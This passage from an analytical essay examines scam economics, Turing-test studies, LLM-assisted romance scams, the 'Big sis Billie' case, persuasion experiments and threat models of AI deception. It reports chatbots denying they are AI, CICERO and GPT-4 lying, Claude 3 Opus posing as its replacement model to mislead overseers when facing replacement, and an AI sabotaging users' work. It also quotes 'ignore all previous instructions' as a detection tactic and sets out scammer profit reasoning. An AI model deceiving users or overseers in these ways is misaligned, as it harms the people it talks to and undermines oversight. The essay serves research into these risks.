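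The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the formula behaves. Let N be 1,000,000, d be 0.001 and G be $100, so that 1,000 people would pay $100 each. A convincing message gets replies from 50% of these people (t = 0.5) and 2% of everyone else (f = 0.02). A crude message gets replies from 30% of the people who would pay (t = 0.3) but only 0.05% of everyone else (f = 0.0005).

| | Convincing message | Crude message |
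|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who would pay | 500 | 300 |
| Replies from people who would not | 19,980 | about 500 |
| Revenue | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Profit if a person answers, at $10 per reply | −$154,800 | $22,005 |
| Profit if a bot answers, at $0.05 per reply | $48,976 | about $29,960 |

If each reply costs the scammer $10 to handle and each victim pays $100, at least 10% of the people who reply must pay for the scammer to break even. About 38% of those who answer the crude message pay, compared with only 2.4% for the convincing one. Switching to the convincing message would bring in 200 more victims, but it would also attract so many people who never pay that the scammer would spend about $984 on conversations for each extra $100 received.

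At five cents per reply, each extra payer costs about $4.92, and the convincing message is more profitable. The two messages are equally profitable when a reply costs about $1.02. Below that, the scammer has no reason to put people off. At five cents, he could talk to all million people and still make $50,000 if every potential payer paid.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every payer is worth the same amount. If a payer is worth more than about $984, the convincing message earns more even at $10 per reply. This may be why romance scammers use plausible approaches despite their high labour costs. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where workers befriend strangers online and managers then push those strangers into fake investments. Victims often lose tens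 or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The workers may open with a text that appears to be meant for someone else, which is much easier to believe than a story about a minister's hidden millions.

Herley replies that a large prize doesn't help a scammer who runs out of money before he wins it. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of going broke before his first success. That risk would matter more to someone working alone than to a syndicate.

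The formula also assumes that every reply costs the scammer the full amount, although a scammer can drop people early. According to Gressel and colleagues, workers in one compound had to learn a target's job, city, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, so that their team could decide whether to continue. Suppose the scammer in the example needed only $1 of work to identify each person who wouldn't pay, but still spent $10 on each payer. The convincing message would then earn $25,020 and the crude one about $26,500, which removes nearly all of the crude message's advantage. Herley's explanation therefore works best when people who won't pay are hard to recognise until late.

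Account locks and spam filters also make sending harder. Jakobsson and Yen (2015), in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, tried to send several hundred old scam emails from new accounts, but Hotmail and Gmail soon locked those accounts, so they continued from Yahoo. Because of a fault in their script, only one of their three Gmail recipients answered the emails automatically, with "Thanks!" That account received 90% of the emails in its inbox, and the other two received about 2%. This was an accident with three accounts, but it suggests that a reply helps a sender's later emails get past the filter, which would favour a message that more people answer.

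Herley assumes that scammers face almost no risk of arrest. *The Economics of Scams* (Miles and Pyne, 2017) finds that adding weak enforcement can increase the number of victims, because it may deter only clumsy scammers, whose failures would have warned people before a skilled scammer reached them. If so, crude scams help to lower the share of people who would pay.

Herley suggests fighting scammers by giving them more time-wasters, which Lenny's recordings did one call at a time. In the worked example, about 2,200 decoys would wipe out the profit from the crude message if each cost the scammer $10. If a bot answered each decoy for five cents, it would take almost 980,000 to wipe out the profit from the convincing message.

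Decoys can do more than waste scammers' time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models AI decoys that talk to AI scammers until they learn which bank account the money should go to, then report the account so it can be closed. In the paper's simulations, scamming stops being profitable once decoys make up a large enough share of the targets, even though both sides have automated their conversations. In its example, fewer than 1,000 decoys would be enough if each closed account cost $50 to replace. These results come from a model and depend on scammers failing to spot the decoys.

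### Has anyone shown that Herley is right?

Herley shows that an implausible message can be profitable, but he has no data on which emails made money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that unsuccessful beginners may have sent most of the Nigerian emails. It also offers simpler explanations. Scammers may have copied friends and relatives who had succeeded with the story, and a Nigerian posing as a Romanian would have trouble producing Romanian documents or a Romanian bank account.

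Copying is compatible with filtering, since people tend to copy what seems to work, and Herley thinks scammers find the best strategy mostly by trial and error. The practical difficulties are a stronger objection, because they would keep scammers using Nigeria even if the name drove away good prospects. If many scammers falsely claimed to be in Nigeria, that would be evidence for Herley, although according to the blog they might have other reasons for choosing it.

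Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant, objects to Herley's description of the targets as the "most gullible". In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, he says the victims were mainly well-educated professionals who trusted their own judgement of risk. He and his mother, an anthropologist, had studied scam emails for seven years, though emails alone are not enough to establish who paid. Even if he is right about the victims, Herley's formula still holds, because it assumes only that potential payers are more likely than other people to answer the message, and those payers could be overconfident professionals. His other complaint, that the argument is a tautology, is weaker, because it is far from obvious that a message could attract more payers and still lose money.

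The closest thing to a test of Herley's argument is a second experiment by Jakobsson and Yen, who showed 107 people eight emails and asked them to pick the main risk in each. People did best on the two traditional Nigerian scams. On the four targeted emails, such as replies to Craigslist advertisements, between 42% and 63% gave naive answers, for example that there was no risk. This supports the claim that the Nigerian story puts most people off, although the participants were looking for risks. It doesn't show whether those who still believe the story are more likely to pay, which Herley's argument also requires.

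A popular version of the argument, found in the University of St Andrews' *The clever reason scammers can’t spell* (2019), extends it to bad spelling. Herley's paper is about the far-fetched story and doesn't discuss spelling. Misspellings also may not filter out many people. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) describes fake emails that deliberately included spelling errors and other clues. So many people clicked that the researchers doubted the clues had been decisive for many of them.

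Phishers, who use fake messages to steal passwords, also have little reason to filter their targets, because they lose nothing when someone opens a fake login page and leaves. The formula would therefore predict convincing emails, and *F for Fake* found that many emails in a phishing archive had no obvious mistakes and often used convincing logos.

### Dating bots had nobody to filter out

Herley's argument does not explain why Ashley Madison's bots were so crude. The bots' opening line, "hi", took no skill to program, but it was plausible and would have put off hardly anyone. The Nigerian emails, by contrast, tell an elaborate story that few people believe.

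Dating sites also charged users before any conversation took place. A man who read "hi" and bought nothing cost Ashley Madison almost no money, so the company had good reason to message as many men as possible and no need to screen out those unlikely to buy. A bot that could hold a conversation would mostly have been useful after the sale, when the engagers normally stopped sending messages.

The bots may have stayed crude because better scripts would have brought in little extra revenue. The company seems never to have tested this, since its comparison in Canada was between engagers and no engagers. By its own account, most of its revenue came from repeat purchases, so a bot that could hold longer conversations with paying men might have earned more. With the software of the time, though, longer conversations would also have given those men more chances to notice that they were talking to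 a bot.

The passcode calls fit the formula better. The program cost little to run, and the criminals wanted as many people as possible to comply, so an implausible story would not have helped them. Soundboard firms had to pay employees, but they could lower the cost of each conversation by having one agent handle several calls at once.

### Who becomes worth talking to

If a conversation costs $10, a scammer will ignore someone known to have only $8 to lose, even if that person is certain to pay. If it costs five cents, that person becomes worth pursuing, and so does a sceptic with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100. Cheap conversation therefore exposes people whom scammers used to ignore because they were too poor or too hard to persuade.

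Language models also remove some of the protection that small groups have. Herley shows that when attacks are expensive, differences among potential victims help protect them. In one of his examples, the most profitable strategy reaches 34% of potential victims when a single scam works on all of them, but only 2% when they fall into 20 groups that each need a different scam. Language models make it cheaper to write for each group. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes a similar limit in hacking, where the cost of human work leads attackers to steal things that are valuable on any computer, such as card numbers, instead of looking for what is most valuable on each one.

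Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that language models would remove the labour that had limited scams and so widen the pool of victims. They were right that conversation could become cheap. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, used language models to play both scammer and buyer in 1,200 conversations about a fake furniture delivery, which cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each. These were short chats, and weeks of courtship would cost more. A real scammer would also need marketplace accounts and a way to move the money, and cheaper conversation doesn't reduce those costs.

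The formula leaves out the cost of building the system. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) puts the cost of developing an AI phishing tool at about $16,120. It estimates that the tool would still be more profitable than human experts against a group of around 5,000 people, but warns that large profits may last only until people adapt.

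In the scam compounds, conversation was already cheap because many of the workers are victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found and befriended scam victims. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this labour still cost less than paying for software to access language models through an API. The workers used ChatGPT to help them write, but the researchers had no reports of a model running the whole scam. For these syndicates, automation may save much less than the drop from $10 to five cents in the worked example.

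*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which analyses scam messages reported on Reddit, found that scams that depend on a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, and notes that ChatGPT and similar tools became widely available at the same time. But language models became the main tool for writing messages in the scam compounds only in 2024, so something else probably caused at least part of the rise.

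## Which conditions still hold when the bot is a language model

People who tested scripted bots usually exposed them by asking something off the script or by noticing a repeated line. A language model can answer nearly any question in fresh words, so those tests should work less well on it. But many people in the earlier cases never tested the bot, so a more fluent bot would have made no difference to them.

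### Off-topic questions and repetition

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) measured how well people can tell a model from a person when they are trying to. Each judge spent five minutes exchanging text messages with a hidden person and a hidden program at the same time, and then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 online workers. Some models were given only a short instruction to pass as human, while others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

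*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a 15-minute version with 205 online workers. The table shows how often judges picked the program over the real person. Guessing would give 50%.

| Program | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
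| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 before the longer test, so the drop from 73% to 59% compares two different models and doesn't show that extra time helped. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison. Among online workers, who took part in both tests, LLaMa's share fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. The extra ten minutes may have helped the judges a little, though both drops could be due to chance. Against LLaMa, the judges still did no better than guessing.

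ELIZA's 23%, the baseline for scripted bots, is how often judges chose wrongly when they had to pick between ELIZA and a real person, not the share of people who take ELIZA for human when they meet it. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test in which each judge had a single partner. ELIZA passed for human 22% of the time and GPT-4 54%. Some of the judges who chose ELIZA in the later test explained that an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic. Rudeness had helped Humphrys's program in 1989, and it may help more now that people expect chatbots to be polite.

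High scores like these, from judges who are looking for machines, are strong evidence about unsuspecting people, though low scores would be weak evidence. If people who know that one of two partners is a machine can't find it, someone on a dating site with no warning and no human for comparison will probably do worse. Judges who knew more about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a model in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for it. The final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, though 36 games is a small sample.

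Some tactics still seem to expose a bot. Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and questions about the weather or human experiences were the least effective. Judges were most accurate when they wrote something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words, or tried a command like "ignore all previous instructions". Epstein's keystroke test may therefore still work on language models, though he used it on an older kind of bot. But few judges tried these things, and Jones and Bergen warn that those who did may have just been better at spotting bots.

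Not knowing a commonly known fact can now suggest that a speaker is human. Samantha West was recognizable as a bot because it couldn't say what is in tomato soup. In the new tests, however, judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they decided that a partner was human because it didn't know something "any AI should know".

Repetition is still a clue, too. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students tried to identify which players in a live group game were language models. One student looked for players who kept saying "totally", and another noticed that the AI "keeps on repeating itself". But students also mistook classmates for AI and voted them out for using correct grammar, reasoning that "kids don't use grammar when typing".

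Speech still gives machines away more often than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that human judges correctly labelled about 84% of spoken dialogues that involved a machine, but mistook about 30% of conversations between two people for conversations with a machine. People who had talked to an AI agent by video for *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) mentioned its voice, its stiff face and the delay before it replied, though at least one said afterwards that they hadn't realised it was an AI. A phone bot therefore still benefits from short calls, as the loan seller did, while a texting bot can let people talk for as long as they like.

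### Excuses for knowing too much

Giving GPT-4.5 the persona of a shy young person who types in slang roughly doubled its score, from 36% to 73%. Ivana's poor English and Lenny's old age had excused how little those bots understood. A language model's usual fault is that it writes too well about too many things, and the persona gives it a reason to write less polished prose and know about fewer subjects.

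Jones and Bergen rightly argue that such tricks can't be the whole explanation, because each model had to seem more human than the real person it was up against. But they also suggest that the human participants might have matched the model if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. The 73% therefore measures how well a model plays a character whom judges readily accept as human, and a fraudster can choose such a character too.

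### A week of messages

Fifteen minutes is short compared with Epstein's four months of letters. Gressel and colleagues interviewed scam-compound insiders and found that much of the work consists of chatting. They also tested whether a model could build trust over a week. They recruited 32 volunteers from a university community and its networks and told them they would get to know two people on WhatsApp. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ten volunteers dropped out for reasons unrelated to the study, leaving 22.

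A chatbot connected directly to WhatsApp would have answered instantly in long, polished paragraphs and never written first. The researchers' software therefore broke replies into short bursts, added small typos and waited up to several minutes before sending them. It summarised each day's chat so that the model could refer back to it. It went offline at night, and after a long silence it sent a light message unless the other person had already said goodbye.

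At the end of the week, participants filled in questionnaires about each partner. They trusted the model more overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). The model also scored higher on reliability and on trust in online communication, but those differences could have been due to chance. Participants sent the model 70% to 80% of all their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% installed it for the model, compared with 18% for the human.

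Those percentages amount to about ten people who installed the model's app and four who installed the human's. With so few people, the gap is clearly beyond chance only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The model also recommended a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle game. The human partners took part as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas scam workers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model outperforms real scammers. It is better evidence that a model can keep up a friendship for a week, although participants had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each partner, and someone contacted by a stranger on a dating site could stop replying.

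Several participants had doubts, usually because their partner knew so much. One woman asked her partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, participants accepted an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". Lenny's makers had to choose his excuses in advance, whereas a language model can make one up to fit the mistake it has just made.

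After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to find something obvious once it is known. That could explain why people felt they should have noticed, but not why so many picked the right partner, since guessing would have given about 11 correct answers. The week of messages must have contained real clues, but as with the scripted bots, most people didn't use them until they had a reason to look.

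### Suspicion is more common, but asking helps less

People now have that reason more often. *RealityTest* surveyed 503 people in the UK, and 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of their examples came from customer service, and few involved fraud. Fraud may be rarer, but people whom a bot fooled completely would also have had no uncertainty to report.

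The researchers also gave 784 people from 49 countries short scenarios and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other side was an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about this. In others, people asked about the speaker's life, requested something like a video call, or didn't probe at all. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might be offended. Better software doesn't remove that risk, which may grow as matches seem more human.

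For asking to work, the bot must also answer honestly. Researchers put people's direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models said they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and the wording of the question made even more difference than the choice of model. When the researchers added "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the models that disclosed this most often, their disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%.

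Gressel and colleagues got a starker result with their romance persona. They asked models from three companies five questions, 20 times each, including "Are you a bot?" and an appeal to the ethics of deceiving people, and none of the models admitted to being an AI. Somebody had to foresee the question and record Samantha West's claim to be a real person, whereas an operator with a language model can write one instruction and the model will adapt the denial to whatever the person asks.

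### "Big sis Billie"

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, packed a bag to visit a friend in New York City. The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot with a young woman's persona that Meta offered on Facebook Messenger. His wife, Linda, pointed out that he no longer knew anyone in the city. He had had a stroke, and his family said he was in a diminished state. Reuters reported the story that August in *Meta’s flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

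The bot told him repeatedly that it was a real woman. One message, quoted by Mothership (2025), read "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" According to The Daily Beast's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured to Meeting*, it also sent him an address and asked whether it should greet him with a hug or a kiss. He hurried out in the dark to catch a train, fell in a car park near Rutgers University and died three days later.

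Meta declined to comment on the circumstances of the death. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* quotes a spokesperson saying that the character "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". Jenner, a television celebrity, had helped Meta promote an earlier version of the character in 2023. The statement doesn't address Billie's claim to be a person, which was the claim that mattered to Wongbandue.

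Meta had openly presented the original character as an AI, but the bot's messages denied that it was one. Any label on his screen would have been a general notice, whereas the denials answered his own messages and came from a character he was fond of. The FTC's order against JDI Dating forbade that company to contradict its disclosures elsewhere, and a bot labeled as an AI contradicts its label when it writes "I'm REAL".

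This is one case, and Wongbandue's stroke makes it a poor guide to how often healthy adults believe a bot over a label. His wife's reaction may be more typical. McCarty reports that she thought he was "being scammed to go into the city and be robbed". She knew something was wrong and, like the Drake University user, looked for a human explanation. The family wasn't too ashamed or isolated to object, and his daughter also pleaded with him to stay home, but he wanted to go.

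The case also differs from the earlier ones because a language model generates its own messages. People at Ashley Madison or a soundboard company wrote or recorded each false line, but Meta's chatbot could have produced an invitation to an apartment in New York without anyone at the company writing it. Reuters reported that Meta's guidelines had let its chatbots make things up.

### What a bot can do once someone is listening

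*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations in which language models or people argued for positions on British policy or asked for a donation. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade weren't told whether their partner was human. The models shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, a model raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

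Much of this advantage came from volume. A model wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. People also rated the models as more human-like under these limits. A bot that poses as a person therefore has to give up much of what makes a model persuasive. It would still argue as well as a trained debater, and most frauds probably require less skill than that.

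People were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a partner's statements that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that it had lied or made things up. The effect on opinions mostly faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading would matter more to a political campaign than to a fraudster who needs only one payment.

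Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect when the chatbot tried to persuade users only when the subject fitted the conversation. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. After four weeks, some of the assistants began to argue in this way against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The users knew that they were talking to an AI but not that it had been instructed to argue against their view.

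After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved support for a monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, though a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small shift. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved support by 21 points. Support was measured immediately afterwards, so some of that effect would probably have faded.

Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings for it. Those who did encounter it mostly got a brief mention, which persuaded them much less than the open conversation persuaded others. The covert group also seem to have sensed the attempt, because they rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it. Yet people rated the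 assistant in the open conversation as far more intent on persuading them, and it still persuaded them much more, so noticing an attempt to persuade is evidently not much protection.

The results are compatible, since both experiments found large effects when a model spent a whole conversation on the subject. The main obstacle for the covert assistant was getting to the subject, which was rarely a problem for the scripted bots. Sendit's users had asked for messages, men had joined Ashley Madison to meet women, and the passcode callers announced a problem with the account in their first sentence. The 1-point result is reassuring about assistants with a hidden political agenda, but it is much weaker evidence about bots that approach people with something they want or fear.

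### How far fraudsters have gone

The clearest figures on real fraud come from the scam compounds. Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a reply, or had the model rewrite a rough draft to sound like, for example, an "upper-class professional". At least three-quarters of the insiders described fake faces or voices, such as face-swaps in short video calls meant to prove the persona was real. Fewer than 35% described trying to automate more of the work, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once.

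These scams are closer to a hybrid bot than to an autonomous one. If a target asked a strange question, a person using a model would answer it. The 34 insiders worked in one kind of fraud in one region, and the researchers reached them through charities and personal contacts. So their answers don't show what share of all fraud involves a language model, or how much more money the scammers make by using one.

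The companies that supply the models may also struggle to detect a romance scam, because it consists mostly of kind messages until someone asks for money. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-scam conversations through three widely used content filters. The filters flagged some of them, but every flag was a mistake, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment.

### What a model changes and what it leaves alone

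Two of the old conditions hardly matter any more for bots that write. An operator with a language model doesn't need a setting where stock phrases or silence seem normal, because the model can reply to what people say. The operator also doesn't need to keep conversations too short or too expensive for people to test the bot. Charging for replies still brings in money, but it no longer protects the bot from awkward questions. Both conditions remain useful on the telephone, where voices and delays still reveal that the caller is a machine.

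The most important condition, that nothing prompted people to think of a machine, has weakened, because many people now wonder whether they are talking to one and some ask. But a suspicious person is also less able to find out, since the bot can deny being a machine and a human with good grammar can be mistaken for one. Built-in excuses have changed more than they have weakened. They now have to explain why the bot forgets things or hide how much it knows, and a model can supply them as needed.

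These studies contain no evidence that wishes, fears or shame now influence people less. The backing of a trusted organisation also matters as before. A university had assured the volunteers on WhatsApp that both partners were people, and Billie appeared on Meta's own messaging service. Checks outside the conversation, such as hanging up and calling the bank, don't depend on how well the bot talks, so they should work as well as before. The exception is the video call, which used to be a good way to check that an online sweetheart was real, but which scam compounds now routinely fake.

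## What the record implies for threat models of AI deception

The phrase "AI deception" covers several dangers, and scripted bots are good evidence about only some of them. It helps to give each danger its own threat model, a description of who could harm whom, how, and under what conditions.

| | Fraud | Deception for revenue | Self-directed deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Criminals using AI | A company whose AI deals with its own users | An AI system with ends of its own |
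| Means | Posing as a bank, an employer or a lover | Fake people, fake interest or hidden motives | False or misleading statements, in use or in testing |
| Target | Anyone with a phone or an inbox | The company's users | Users and developers |
| Harm | Stolen money and accounts | Payments, wasted time, confided secrets | People trust a system that they would otherwise restrict |
| Closest pre-LLM cases | Passcode calls, fake help desks | Ashley Madison, JDI, Sendit | None |

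### Criminals and companies

The passcode callers are direct evidence about fraud, although their program only had to collect a few digits. Criminals now give language models more of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam networks that used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging, and less obviously written by a non-native speaker, than those of traditional scams. One network often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their social media posts about golf. The choice of opening probably mattered at least as much as the wording.

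Nobody has good figures on how much AI adds to fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, notes that people and institutions often hesitate to report fraud involving AI because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. Ashley Madison customers deceived by the site's chatbots had the same reasons not to report it.

The evidence is strongest for deception by companies, because investigators and hackers obtained their internal records. A company also has advantages over a criminal, since users come to it, it controls what they see, and it already has a way to charge them.

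Language models could make this kind of deception harder to prove. Ashley Madison's employees discussed the fake women in emails that later incriminated the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating users. A companion app trained to keep people talking might therefore learn to plead loneliness whenever someone says goodnight, even if no employee asked for that. The user would be just as deceived, but an investigator would find no email about it, and some disclosure laws require proof of intent.

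### A system with ends of its own

The older scripted chatbots show that even unsophisticated software can deceive people. Each bot carried out its operator's aim and had no goals of its own, so these cases provide no evidence about whether an AI system would try to deceive anyone for its own ends.

Evidence about that has to come from AI systems themselves. Park, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed early examples in *AI deception* (2024). They counted a system as deceptive if it systematically caused false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. One example was CICERO, which Meta trained to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta had tried to make it largely honest, but it broke promises to other players. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. In another example, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to help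 with a CAPTCHA and told the worker that it needed help because it had a vision impairment.

The survey's examples show that systems can deceive in ways nobody scripted, but people had set the systems' goals. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, and researchers had given GPT-4 its task. The same limit applies to a test that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces. Researchers instructed Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs and showed it messages suggesting that it would be replaced. When someone posing as management asked about the missing new model, Claude claimed to be that model. This is good evidence that a model can choose to deceive its overseers in pursuit of a goal, but weaker evidence about what it would do without an instruction to defend that goal at all costs.

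### Why harm may not need a capable deceiver

The argument that even crude deception can do a lot of harm starts from a simple product:

Harm = people reached × share who comply × average loss

A more capable deceiver can get a larger share of people to comply, and perhaps increase their losses. But an operator can also raise these numbers by choosing a better setting or reaching more people, and has an incentive to continue as long as the deception brings in money.

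In the university telephone experiment, the tax story possibly tricked 2% of people and the payroll story 7% when both calls showed a local number. A better program that doubled the tax story's success would have reached only 4%, so changing the story had a larger effect, and it required no better technology. Sendit relied on scale. Its maker allegedly sent 279 million fake messages and continued even after Apple threatened to remove the app.

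A test of persuasive skill would have missed the danger of Ashley Madison's software. Its published lines would not have changed anyone's mind, so it would have scored close to zero. Yet monthly revenue in Canada nearly doubled after the company switched the software back on. Most of the persuasion came from the design of the website, which gathered men who hoped to hear from women and charged them to reply.

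Even simple bots seem able to do harm by deceiving people. Capability still matters, because a language model can deceive in settings where a script would fail, such as a week of friendly messages with someone who asks questions. Greater capability therefore increases the number of situations in which deception works, but many of them existed before language models.

The argument is weaker for self-directed deception, in which an AI system deceives for its own ends. In each of the old cases, a human operator chose the setting and wanted the money. Developers may well give an AI system a setting that favours deception, where users expect help and the system can access their files. But the product above assumes that somebody is trying to deceive, and it remains uncertain whether an AI system acting for itself would try.

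### Are evaluators harder to fool than customers?

People who evaluate AI systems have training, logs and a reason to be suspicious, unlike men on dating sites, who were not trying to catch a machine. This is a good objection as far as formal testing goes. TIME's reporters took about an hour to establish that Samantha West's voice was a recording, and the researchers who studied Yahoo's chat rooms built a program that detected every labelled bot sample in their test.

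Expertise without suspicion protected people much less, as Epstein found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people who knew a lot about AI, or used it often, were just as likely to be deceived as others. An engineer who tests a model for deception in the morning may use it to summarise documents that afternoon, working to a deadline and no more suspicious than an ordinary user.

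One experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to a scenario in which an AI sabotages someone's work than any dating site is. In it, 108 people did a realistic task with 40,000 words of documents and a $30 incentive. In half an hour, an AI that was sabotaging their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The experiment didn't compare the AI with a human saboteur, so the result doesn't show that the AI was unusually good at sabotage.

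### Can small concessions add up to a catastrophe?

Paying $9.99 to identify an admirer is much less risky than giving an AI system control of something dangerous. People usually take more care when more is at stake, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as one reason manipulation may be harder in real life than in the laboratory.

Some victims lost a great deal of money, up to £277,000 to one gang that used human callers as well as automated messages. A large loss can begin with a request that looks small, such as one for a six-digit code from their phone, so people don't always know when to be more careful.

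But none of the cases resembles a catastrophe, and organisations have protections that individuals lack. Suppose three people must approve a dangerous request, and each has a 7% chance of being fooled, as with the payroll call. If they judge independently, all three will be fooled about once in 2,900 attempts. A fraudster can make 2,900 attempts because the people who refuse him don't know each other. An AI system inside a company probably can't, since each refusal might start an investigation. If each refusal had a 10% chance of starting one, the system would have only a 12% chance of avoiding investigation after 20 refusals.

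All of these numbers except the 7% are invented, and the protection disappears if the second and third person trust the first. The protection also requires somebody to follow up on reports. A Californian's complaint to the state's attorney general did not expose Ashley Madison's bots. The objection to reasoning directly from dating bots to catastrophe therefore holds if the organisation checks independently and investigates what it finds.

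### Won't people adapt?

People and institutions learned from earlier deception. Many of the university employees already knew about tax scams, and FTC staff withdrew their approval of soundboard calls.

But this learning was slow and narrow. FTC staff took seven years to change their minds, and employees who knew about fake tax agents could still fall for a fake payroll office. Warnings work best against a trick that stays the same, and a language model makes the trick easy to change. A society can't adapt to a deception it hasn't discovered, though adaptation will probably keep reducing the harm from familiar frauds.

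### How AI companies write their threat models

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that state which dangers they test for and what would make a model too risky to release without further precautions. Most of the debate about manipulation is over whether these frameworks should include it as one of those dangers.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a critical level for models with "manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". The change must happen "in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with the model, and must reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google calls this level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

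Google defines "additional" relative to a world without generative AI. Ashley Madison and the passcode callers belong to that world, so a language model that did only what they did would add nothing by this measure, however many people it deceived. This is a sensible way to judge whether a new model makes matters worse, but it means that a model can fall below the critical level and still be good enough for large-scale fraud.

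Google argues against very costly protection for the weights of such a model (the files needed to run it), because the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. The old cases partly support this, since courts and regulators did eventually act. But slow harm is easier to defend against only if people can see it. Ashley Madison deceived its customers slowly for more than a decade, and for most of that time the delay benefited the company.

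OpenAI has moved in the other direction. In its first framework, a 2023 beta, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model reached the top level for persuasion only if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. That is an extremely high bar compared with the old cases. Yodel, for example, kept calling even though it won only about one customer in every half a million calls.

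OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the list to three categories, which do not include persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that the problem needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and calls it "entirely unpersuasive". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026 after a model came close to a critical level for cyberattacks.

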